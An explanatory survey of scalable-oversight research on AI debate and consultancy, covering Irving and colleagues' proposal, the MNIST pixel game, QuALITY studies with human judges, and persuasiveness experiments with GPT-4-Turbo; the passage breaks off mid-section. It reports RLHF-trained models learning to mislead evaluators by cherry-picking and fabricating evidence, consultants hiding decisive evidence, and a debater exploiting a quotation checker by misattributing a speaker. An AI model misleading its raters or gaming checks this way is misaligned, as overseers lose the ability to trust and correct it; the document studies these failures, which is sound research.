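# Debate and consultancy experiments: do truthful answers win with judges?

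## What debate and consultancy experiments ask

Debate and consultancy experiments test whether a judge can identify a true answer with help from experts who know more than the judge but may be arguing for something false. In a debate, two equally capable experts defend opposing answers. In a consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, defends one answer, and the judge may question the consultant. Experts and judges can be people or language models. AI safety researchers have run these experiments since 2018 as part of work on scalable oversight, the search for ways for people or weaker models to supervise more knowledgeable or capable AI systems.

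Such methods are needed because of how developers train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Whether an output is true affects training only through the raters' judgments. If the raters cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, training rewards answers that sound right to them.

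Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models of about seven billion parameters, one to write short programs and one to answer questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages that most debate experiments use. Human evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against the passage, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, they approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the setup, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In one QuALITY setup, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to cherry-pick evidence and sometimes to make it up. The evaluators would presumably have caught more of this with unlimited time, but the time limit represents the situation that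 matters, in which nobody can check everything. The problem persists in newer models, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies the same failure when an AI judge supplies the reward during training.

### Lying and refuting

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the judge an ally as capable as the system being supervised, by using a copy of that system. Both copies see a question and state an answer. They then play a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as a hypothesis to test, which may hold in some settings and fail in others.

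If truthful answers win with judges, honesty should be the best strategy for a debater trained to win. Suppose an honest debater beats a lying one with probability *p*, and two debaters using the same strategy each win half the time. When *p* is above one half, a debater in an honest pair who switches to lying lowers their chance of winning from 1/2 to 1 − *p*, while a debater in a lying pair who switches to honesty raises it from 1/2 to *p*. Mutual honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, and mutual lying is not. This argument requires *p* to be above one half on every question, because a debater who does better with honesty on nine questions in ten can still gain by lying on the tenth if they can tell which one it is.

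An example from Irving and colleagues shows how a weak judge could referee between two much stronger players. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, which the judge cannot count. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, and subtracting this from her total gives her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-counts is also false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do a little arithmetic and test that number for primality.

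Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory. They model the judge as a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, *H* can settle problems in the class P. If one player can give it a solution *x* to check, it can settle problems in NP. A debate of two statements can settle questions of the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), that is, whether question *q* has an opening statement *x* that the judge accepts whatever the reply *y*. With polynomially many alternating statements and perfect play, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, including problems such as perfect play in turn-limited Go.

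Real arguments may not split so cleanly, and real debaters do not play perfectly. The honest side may face what Barnes and Christiano (2020) called an obfuscated argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes this as a chain so long and complicated that the honest debater has no concise rebuttal. The two sides must also be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Finally, training has to reach the honest equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to catch lies through lack of practice, and are then beaten by the first one to start lying again.

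### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Dialogue models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate worth judging, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to name a digit from only a few nonzero pixels chosen at random. The version trained on six pixels was right 59.4% of the time, and the version trained on four was right 48.2% of the time.

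The debate added two players who could see the whole image, one claiming the true digit and the other a false one. They committed to these claims at the start, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge network had its six (or four). The player whose digit the network rated as more likely won. A search program with full access to the judge chose the pixels for both players, so both played close to the best possible game. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four.

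Those figures are the ones people usually quote, but they somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, because the network chose among ten digits when judging alone and only between two in the debate. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not have to commit to a digit. The network again chose among all ten, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The honest player won 74.4% of these games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. By this measure, debate adds 15 and 11.5 percentage points to the judge's accuracy, compared with 29.5 and 37 in the usual figures. Having to commit also made the game harder for the liar, because the honest player could choose pixels that counted against one known false digit. The liar did worse under this rule even though the researchers let it try all nine false digits on every image and counted the image as a loss for the honest player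 if any of them worked.

The liar can choose which pixels to reveal but cannot change them. Suppose the image is a 7 and the liar claims it is a 1. The liar will reveal pixels from the upright stroke, where the two digits look alike. The honest player needs to reveal only a pixel or two from the far end of the top bar, where a 1 has no ink, and the liar cannot hide them again. Irving and colleagues say more generally that debate works only if the evidence the players reveal cannot itself be a lie. For example, two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody uncovers the coin.

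Which lies succeed also depends on what evidence the rules allow. In the six-pixel game, successful lies tended to be claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to their rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels. Under that rule, a player trying to prove that a digit was not an 8 could not show an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

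Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the debaters talk freely about a photograph of a cat or a dog and can each reveal one pixel in the whole game. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and Bob knows that it is not, he can reveal the pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he is in effect agreeing with her. A little checkable evidence can therefore support many claims that nobody checks. The researchers found lying extremely difficult in this game, but they had only played it informally.

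### Putting the judge between ignorance and an answer key

It is hard to test whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves while few such systems exist. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than specialists. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, which had absorbed a lot of medical research but also a lot of unreliable material. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from the model without help from clinicians or the medical literature, and clinicians then grade the result.

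Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) first tried the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, simplifying it by using an existing answer key in place of the specialists. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. On QuALITY, participants had five minutes per question about a story that takes at least fifteen minutes to read. They scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant, while the assistant alone scored at most 66.9%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the participants' score rose from 57.2% to 75.4% with the assistant. The results leave out two of the ten participants, who scored too well unaided to count as non-experts.

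Nobody had told that assistant to mislead anyone. Debate and consultancy experiments also use an answer key, which researchers treat as the ground truth, but they add an expert who is told to defend a false answer. Most also create the knowledge gap artificially, by hiding from the judge a text that the experts can read.

### One debate and one consultancy

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) sets out rules that later experiments mostly adapt. In an invented example, a judge must decide why a captain turned his ship back in a science-fiction story the judge has not read. The correct answer is that he had sealed orders, and the wrong one is that he lost his nerve.

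The experimenters randomly assign one answer to each debater. The judge first states how likely each answer seems, and because the judge hasn't read the story, these probabilities will be close to even. Both debaters then write an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each statement can be at most 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The interface highlights quotations so that the judge knows they are word for word from the story. For example, one debater quotes a line about the captain's shaking hands, and the other quotes a line in which he burns a letter. The judge comments, asks what was in the letter, and gives new probabilities. The first debater says that the letter came from the captain's wife, and the second quotes the sentence that mentions the admiralty seal. The judge sees neither reply until both are in, because liars tend to take longer and the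 delay could give them away. The judge can then stop or accept a penalty for another round.

A judge who continues the debate *t* times and ends by giving probability *p* to the correct answer scores log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t* points. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1, and one who stops at 90% on the correct answer after one extra round scores about −0.2. Under this rule, judges do best by reporting what they believe and stopping once another round is unlikely to teach them much.

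In a consultancy, the judge has the same question and the same two answers but hears from only one expert. Suppose this consultant is assigned to argue that the captain lost his nerve. The consultant gets twice the space, 1,500 characters with up to 500 of quotation, so that the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. The consultant quotes the passage about the shaking hands. The judge asks whether anyone told the captain to turn back, and the consultant replies that a captain answers to no one aboard his own ship, and quotes a line that supports this. Every quotation is accurate, but the consultant never mentions the letter, and the judge doesn't ask about it because he or she has no reason to suspect it exists.

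Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, a person who lacks the relevant knowledge deals with a single source that has it but can't be trusted. In ordinary RLHF, a model may come to mislead its raters, but nobody knows how often or on which questions. In consultancy, the misleading is deliberate, and the consultant defends the wrong answer exactly half the time. This even split also makes the comparison with debate more informative. A debate judge learns nothing from the fact that an answer has a defender, since each answer has one. If consultants were right 80% of the time, however, a judge could score 80% by always believing them. The even split is less realistic, since a model trained with RLHF may well be right far more than half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that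 it probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat.

### Keeping score

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. In a debate one side always holds the correct answer, so judge accuracy is the honest debater's win rate. It estimates the *p* in the equilibrium argument, but only against the dishonest debaters used in the experiment. In the pixel game, the search program lied almost as well as possible. A student or a prompted language model may miss lies that would have worked, in which case a high win rate for honesty is weaker evidence of what training would produce.

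Consultancy accuracy needs two terms. If the judge believes a share *h* of honest consultants and a share *d* of dishonest ones, then

accuracy = ½ [*h* + (1 − *d*)].

A judge who believes 90% of honest consultants and 40% of dishonest ones scores 75%. A judge who believes every consultant or none scores 50%, the same as a coin flip. Researchers commonly measure these two rates by running each question twice, once with the consultant on each side, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. If consultants became so persuasive that judges always believed them, accuracy would be 50% regardless of who the judges were. Greater persuasiveness doesn't force accuracy to 50% in debate, because two debaters cannot both persuade the judge.

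Beating consultancy is not enough to show that debate helps, since the judge might have done as well with no arguments at all. Researchers therefore also record a direct-answer baseline, the judge's accuracy when it sees only the question and the possible answers. Where the experiment hides a text there is a natural ceiling too, the accuracy of a judge who gets to read it. The two together show what share of the gap a protocol recovers:

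share recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy alone).

Khan and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4-Turbo generation on QuALITY. Their language-model judges scored 48% alone, 75.6% with debate and 92.5% with the text. Debate closed 27.6 points of the 44.5-point gap between judging alone and judging with the text, or about 62%. Consultancy, at 54%, closed about 13%. Their human judges scored 60% alone and 88% after debates, which closes nearly the whole gap if the ceiling is the 89% that other researchers had reported for readers of the full stories. The true ceiling is probably higher, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and they regard 89% as a lower bound.

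The share also depends heavily on the floor, which is the judge's unaided accuracy. Hiding a story pushes that accuracy towards chance and leaves a lot to recover, whereas a judge can at least try to solve a mathematics problem alone. Mathematics problems also have no hidden text to give the judge, and so no ceiling of this kind, so the main comparison is with the judge's unaided answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It examines whether a weaker judge gives a stronger model more accurate rewards after a debate than after a consultancy or after seeing the answer with no argument.

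## Human debaters and a story the judge cannot read

In 2022 and 2023, overlapping teams at New York University published three experiments on whether human-written arguments help a judge. All three used the same collection of questions. In both 2022 experiments, people who read arguments for two opposing answers were no more accurate than people who didn't, but in the 2023 experiment, judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy.

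The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), for which 22 freelance writers read long texts, mostly science-fiction stories, and wrote four-option questions about them. Five people then answered each question with only 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and three to five others answered it with no time limit. Pang and colleagues kept the 6,737 questions that most of the untimed readers thought unambiguous and on which a majority agreed about the answer. About half of these count as hard, meaning that most of the timed readers got them wrong. When new readers answered a sample of the questions without a time limit, their majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of the sample and 89.1% of the hard questions in it. The hard questions suit debate experiments because the answer is in the text and careful readers mostly agree on it, but people who skim rarely find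 it.

### Arguments for readers in a hurry

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each writer read the story, wrote up to 500 characters and attached one to three short quotations. Writers earned ten cents when a judge picked a correct answer they had defended and fifty cents when a judge picked a wrong one they had defended, because a convincing case for a wrong answer is harder to write. The released collection contains 2,944 arguments about 112 texts.

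The 194 crowd workers who acted as judges could see the story for only 90 seconds. In some rounds they had only the story, and in others they also had the quotations from both sides, or both the quotations and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues give the results for three groups of questions, which differ in how they picked the wrong answer. Depending on the group, workers scored 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with the quotations added, and 67.7% to 71.7% with quotations and arguments. In every group, accuracy was lower with the arguments than with the quotations alone, by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Parrish and colleagues interpret this as no clear effect rather than as harm.

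The workers may hardly have read the arguments. They took a median of 57 seconds with arguments and 54 seconds with only quotations, although the two arguments could add 1,000 characters. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they ignored the arguments from the start or gave up on them after finding them misleading. Those who reported reading the arguments did no better than those who ignored them. Parrish and colleagues also suspected the arguments didn't help because the two writers never answered each other.

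*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding rebuttals. The researchers hired ten writers to attack the existing arguments. They tried out 32 judges, kept the more accurate half, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment instead of 90 seconds. The judges could still see the story. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and could abstain.

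With only the story and quotations, these judges were right 74.8% of the time on both occasions. When they also had arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges did best by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without. The arguments had no statistically significant effect in any of these comparisons.

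Bad writing probably doesn't explain the result. Members of the team reread a sample of the arguments and rebuttals and gave them average marks above seven out of ten. They judged that 85% to 90% of the rebuttals addressed the opposing argument. They also noticed that on some questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers were somewhat defensible and the two sides looked about equally convincing.

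The null result is also narrower than the papers' titles suggest, because the comparison group already had quotations chosen by two opposing writers, which are a good part of what a debate provides. In the single-turn experiment, workers with both quotations and arguments beat workers with the story alone by 1.0 to 5.2 points. The arguments added nothing to the quotations for workers who could also search the story.

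### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story, and they recruited stronger debaters. Their 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The researchers wanted people who could stand in for future AI systems because, as Bowman (2023) recalls in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, language models could "just barely start to do a task like this" when the work began.

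The researchers used only hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories, and only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. They dropped questions that readers thought a sentence or two of the story could settle, since a debater could win those with one quotation. The judge saw the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one and had little basis for choosing between them. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%. The sessions followed the rules described earlier, including the penalty of 0.05 points for each extra round.

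Michael and colleagues print several sessions on one question about the story *The Cool War*. A Soviet agent, Pashkov, sells ammunition to two Cubans, and the judge must decide why. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the dishonest side quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge's probability for the correct answer fell to 30%. The honest side then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, so that the theft looks like their work. After three rounds, the judge's probability for the correct answer was 99%.

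In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same argument about disturbance, and quoted the passage where Pashkov pockets the invoice but never said where the invoice ended up. The suspicious judge asked what someone defending the other answer would cite. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans had been arrested, but added that this would be hard to argue convincingly. The judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, then for proof of Pashkov's intentions, and gave up after eleven rounds, assigning a 60% probability to the wrong answer and remarking that the consultant might be hiding something. The researchers picked this question because debate had worked on it and consultancy hadn't, so it illustrates how a consultancy can fail but doesn't measure how often that happens.

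The judge of the debate continued twice after the first round and scored log₂(0.99) − 0.05 × 2, or about −0.11. The judge of the consultancy continued ten times and scored log₂(0.40) − 0.05 × 10, or about −1.82. A judge who stopped at once with 50% on each answer would have scored −1. Because the score is logarithmic, a confident mistake lowers it far more than a hesitant one. If the judge of the consultancy had been 99% sure of the wrong answer, the first term would have been −6.6 instead of −1.3.

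### Results for people and for GPT-4

Human participants judged all 413 sessions between February and August 2023. In some sessions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters or consultant.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | New quotation per round (characters, limit 500) | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
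| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Michael and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew the story would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time, because the debaters who had read it thought some of the key's answers were arguable or wrong. If we assume judges start at 50% accuracy, human debate closed about 80% of the gap between 50% and 92.5%, and human consultancy closed about 56%.

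The ten-point difference between debate and consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a rough 95% interval for it runs from about zero to 21 points. The researchers began with debates in February and developed consultancy only in June, by which time some participants had left and others had joined. It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. By the summer the judges had more practice in general, which should have helped consultancy, but most of that practice was in judging debates. When Michael and colleagues adjusted for who was judging, the difference was still only just significant (p = 0.0487). That adjustment does not account for changes over time or for the many sessions that shared a story or even a question.

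Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long, but that figure compares only the number of rounds. Debaters used more of their allowance in each round, so judges had only about a tenth less argument to read. The difference in evidence was larger, with debaters revealing 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need fewer quotations because a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent doesn't challenge it, whereas a consultant has to support every claim. Irving and colleagues had relied on the same effect in their game with photographs of cats and dogs.

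These low percentages matter because a debate no longer tests debate once the judge can read the whole story. Bowman points out that the debaters would eventually quote all of it if the debate ran long enough. With 500 characters of quotation per round and stories of about 27,700 characters, that would take roughly 55 rounds.

Calibration error measures how far a judge's stated confidence is from the judge's actual accuracy. A perfectly calibrated judge is right on 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence. Human debate had the lowest error, but its judges were still overconfident at the top of the scale, where they were right 88% of the time when at least 95% confident. Bowman finds this worrying as well as encouraging, since judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions even though the students had come in for several hours a week over several months.

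In consultancy, judges got most answers right but were so overconfident that they would have scored better by declaring 50% at the start and stopping there. A judge who put 74% on an answer every time and was right 74% of the time would average about −0.83 before any penalty for extra rounds. The actual average was −1.24, and the penalty for four rounds explains at most 0.2 of the difference.

### Good liars and bad ones

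Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at lying, and judges were right in 87% of the sessions in which it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches the model in a clumsy lie, or gets it to make a good case for the other side, can be fairly sure that it has the wrong answer, whereas an honest consultant gives the judge no such evidence and the judge remains unsure. Participants learned to ask GPT-4 to summarise the whole story, because it sometimes revealed the answer it was supposed to be arguing against.

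GPT-4 was a poor debater too. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for humans. When two copies of it argued about Pashkov and the Cubans, both kept citing the same line about disturbance, and the judge was still at 50% several rounds later. Because the debaters were so weak, the lack of any advantage for debate over consultancy (78% against 80%) is weak evidence about debate between competent models. Khan and colleagues later got much better debates from models on the same dataset.

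### Would more skilled debaters help?

Judges were more accurate in debate when the arguers were people, who were more skilled than GPT-4 (84% versus 78%), but less accurate in consultancy (74% versus 80%). Michael and colleagues find this hopeful because, if the trend continued, debate would become more useful as AI systems became more persuasive and harder to supervise in other ways.

The accuracy figures only weakly support this. Neither change is statistically significant, and by a rough calculation a combined swing of this size would occur by chance about one time in seven. GPT-4 also differed from the student debaters in more than skill. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest, which probably made it worse at defending wrong answers than at arguing in general. The fall in consultancy accuracy may therefore reflect that training as much as any difference in skill.

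The researchers' other argument comes from the sessions in which the judge was wrong, about two dozen debates and a similar number of consultancies. They labelled by hand what had gone wrong in each session, often using several labels for one session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A more skilled consultant would presumably hide it even better. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not made good use of evidence in the story, and a more skilled debater would miss less of it.

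Judges caused many of the other failures in debates. In 38% they overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In 33% they stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could reply to their final reasoning. The penalty for continuing is too small to justify this. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure can expect to score 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about −0.47. At 92% the expected score is about −0.40, so even a round that raises the judge's confidence by only those two points gains more than the 0.05-point penalty. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges were also trying to save their own time and effort. Requiring one more round after any change of mind would prevent some of these errors without better debaters.

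The failed debates support only limited conclusions, because dishonest debaters can improve too. The labels cover what the honest side could have done better when it lost, but not what the dishonest side could have done better in the 84% of debates that it lost. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed winning strategies or given up too easily. They explain that rereading the debates wouldn't settle the matter, because someone would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the honest debater could have answered it and whether the judge would have believed it.

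Debaters defending the correct answer didn't always stick to the truth either. In at least one debate, such a debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. Irving and colleagues had proposed that a debater caught lying should automatically lose, but Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because even an honest debater can misread a story. Judges usually punished obvious lies anyway.

Later experiments have given more support to the conclusion that judges become more accurate as debaters improve than to the conclusion that they become less accurate as consultants improve. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, reports that judge accuracy rose with debater skill in two further projects that used language models as debaters. In one of them, accuracy also fell as consultants improved, but he discounts this result because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.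 In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges of one-turn consultancies became more accurate as the consultants became more skilled, the opposite of what the comparison between GPT-4 and people suggested.

### Why 2022 and 2023 came out differently

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for why their experiment did better than the earlier ones: the debates had no fixed length, the judges could ask questions, and the judges could not read the story.

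Extra rounds alone are probably not the reason. In the two-turn experiment of 2022, judges did no better after reading the rebuttals than before. In the self-play experiments, judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Michael and colleagues argue that the possibility of another round gives a debater a reason not to say anything an opponent could expose. Neither comparison tests this, because both used a fixed number of turns.

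Informal early trials by Michael and colleagues provide some evidence that questions from the judge matter. In these trials, the debaters argued without any input from the judge until both agreed to stop. Judges were often left with basic confusions, and honest debaters stopped too soon because they overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who hadn't read the story. The researchers give no accuracy figures for these trials.

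Hiding the story probably made a larger difference. In 2022 a judge who distrusted both writers could look for the answer in the story, and 90 seconds of looking was enough to score well above chance. In 2023 the judge could see only what the debaters chose to reveal, so the debaters could contribute more and the judge had no reason to ignore them. Michael and colleagues warn that the accuracy figures from the two years are not comparable because of this difference.

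The two sets of experiments also made different comparisons, which may be enough to reconcile their results. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help judges who already have quotations from both sides, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing experts help judges more than one who may be lying. Debate could beat consultancy even if the arguments were useless, because the honest debater quotes what a dishonest consultant would leave out. In the debate about Pashkov, the quotation about the invoice may have mattered more than the arguments. Michael and colleagues did not have judges read both sides' quotations without the arguments, so it is unclear how far above 50% the judges' accuracy would have been with the quotations alone.

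## Language models optimised to persuade

Between November 2023 and January 2024, Khan and colleagues compared debate and consultancy on the same dataset, using GPT-4-Turbo and other models of that period. Debate clearly outperformed consultancy, which it had not done when GPT-4 argued in the 2023 experiment. They also studied how a judge's accuracy changes as the arguers become more persuasive, because training models to win debates trains them to persuade.

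### Three rounds and 900 words

Khan and colleagues first tried debate without hiding any information from the judge, and it mostly failed. Copies of GPT-4 argued before another copy of GPT-4 on ten sets of questions, and on nine of them the judge was less accurate than a single copy with the best standard prompt. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Claude 2, a weaker model, also gained nothing from judging GPT-4's debates on MMLU exam questions. The researchers think the judges could ignore the arguments and rely on their own knowledge. They therefore switched to questions about stories that only the debaters could read, so their positive results apply only to judges who lack information that the debaters have.

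The main experiments used the same kind of hard QuALITY questions as the 2023 experiment. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, writing their arguments simultaneously. Their prompt included advice to make their case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second and answer criticism in the third. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words from the experts either way. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation.

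Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same prompt, apart from the answer each had to defend. They did not coach the dishonest debater in deception, since someone using debate for real oversight would not know which debater was dishonest.

They also selected human judges without using the answer key, because real oversight may not have one. They recruited 30 people at $35 an hour and trained them for a week on easier questions about magazine articles, showing them the correct answers afterwards. They then kept 21 of them, based on how well the recruits agreed with each other on harder questions and explained their verdicts. In the final test, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions without learning whether they were right.

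### People were harder to fool than models

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full text | 92.5% | not measured |

The figure for human judges without arguments comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because the same judges worked on the same questions. Debate beat consultancy both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they questioned the experts (p = 0.048).

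Human judges did much better than model judges in consultancy, and dishonest consultants caused most of the human judges' errors. In debates, the human judges were somewhat underconfident, whereas judges in the 2023 experiment were overconfident when they felt most certain. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict given with less than 75% confidence after a fixed debate, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

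When several people judged the same question in separate debates, combining their answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, a majority vote over repeated judgments of the same transcript raised accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. This suggests that some of the model's errors in debate were random, while its errors in consultancy usually recurred when it judged the same transcript again.

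Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 errors by human judges. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% it had not properly answered its opponent.

One failed debate was about a story in which two visitors to Earth tell each other why they have come. Paul is looking for new sources of meat, and the narrator is scouting for places where tourists can watch wars. The question was what Paul was doing in Tangier. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's words and attributed them to Paul. The software marked the quotation as verified because it checks only the wording, not the speaker. The honest debater objected, but kept repeating Paul's reply without the surrounding lines that showed who was speaking. The judge gave the wrong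 answer a 55% probability.

### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

To compare debaters, Khan and colleagues started from the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge chooses a debater's answer. Because some answers are easier to defend, they ran each match twice with the sides swapped and averaged the two win rates. Suppose a debater wins 80% of the time when defending correct answers and 40% when defending wrong ones. Its average win rate is 60%, so it is more persuasive than its opponent. Researchers can calculate this average without knowing which answers are correct, because both debaters defend every answer.

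They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a system from chess that puts all the players on one scale. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^−0.25), or about 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and the 60% win rate in the example corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. The researchers chose the ratings that best reproduced the observed win rates, with unoptimised Claude 2.1 set at zero. Their main GPT-4-Turbo debater had an average rating of 141 across three model judges, so it should beat unoptimised Claude 2.1 in about 69% of debates.

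These ratings measure success with a particular judge. A debater can raise its rating by finding better evidence or by writing in a way the judge happens to like.

### Choosing the most persuasive argument

In their main experiments, the researchers made the debaters more persuasive without training them, mostly through best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes *N* versions of an argument and a second model picks one. The second model, called the preference model, was usually GPT-4-Turbo and, like the judge, could not see the story. It read each version next to a stand-in reply in which the opponent merely insisted on being right, and estimated the probability that the answer defended in that version was correct. The version with the highest probability went into the debate. In one example, two arguments about whether a narrator admired a man scored 99.98% and 95.4%, so the debate used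 the first.

In the other method, critique-and-refinement, a critic model that had read the story wrote up to 16 critiques of an argument, typically pointing out repeated quotations or suggesting better ones. A preference model picked the most helpful critique, and the debater rewrote its argument using it.

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters by applying these methods in different amounts to GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, then entered them in a tournament. Each debater faced four opponents of roughly similar strength on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The choice of model affected the ratings more than the optimisation did. For example, GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-32 won 82% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-8.

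Best-of-N helped the weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a lot. At best-of-16, it beat its own unselected arguments 77% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo gained much less from extra samples, winning only 53% of debates at best-of-16 against itself at best-of-4. Critique-and-refinement hardly helped GPT-4-Turbo, which won 50.4% of debates with 16 critiques against itself with none.

### Better debaters helped the judge and better consultants hurt

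After the tournament, Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged these debates and picked the correct answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. The same was true when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, although GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater skill. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants won more often.

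To explain the result for debate, the researchers gave each debater two further ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. The difference between the two ratings is the correct-answer advantage. Debaters had higher ratings for defending correct answers, and the advantage grew with their overall rating.

In a debate between two copies of a model, the rating formula turns this advantage directly into judge accuracy:

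accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−advantage/400)).

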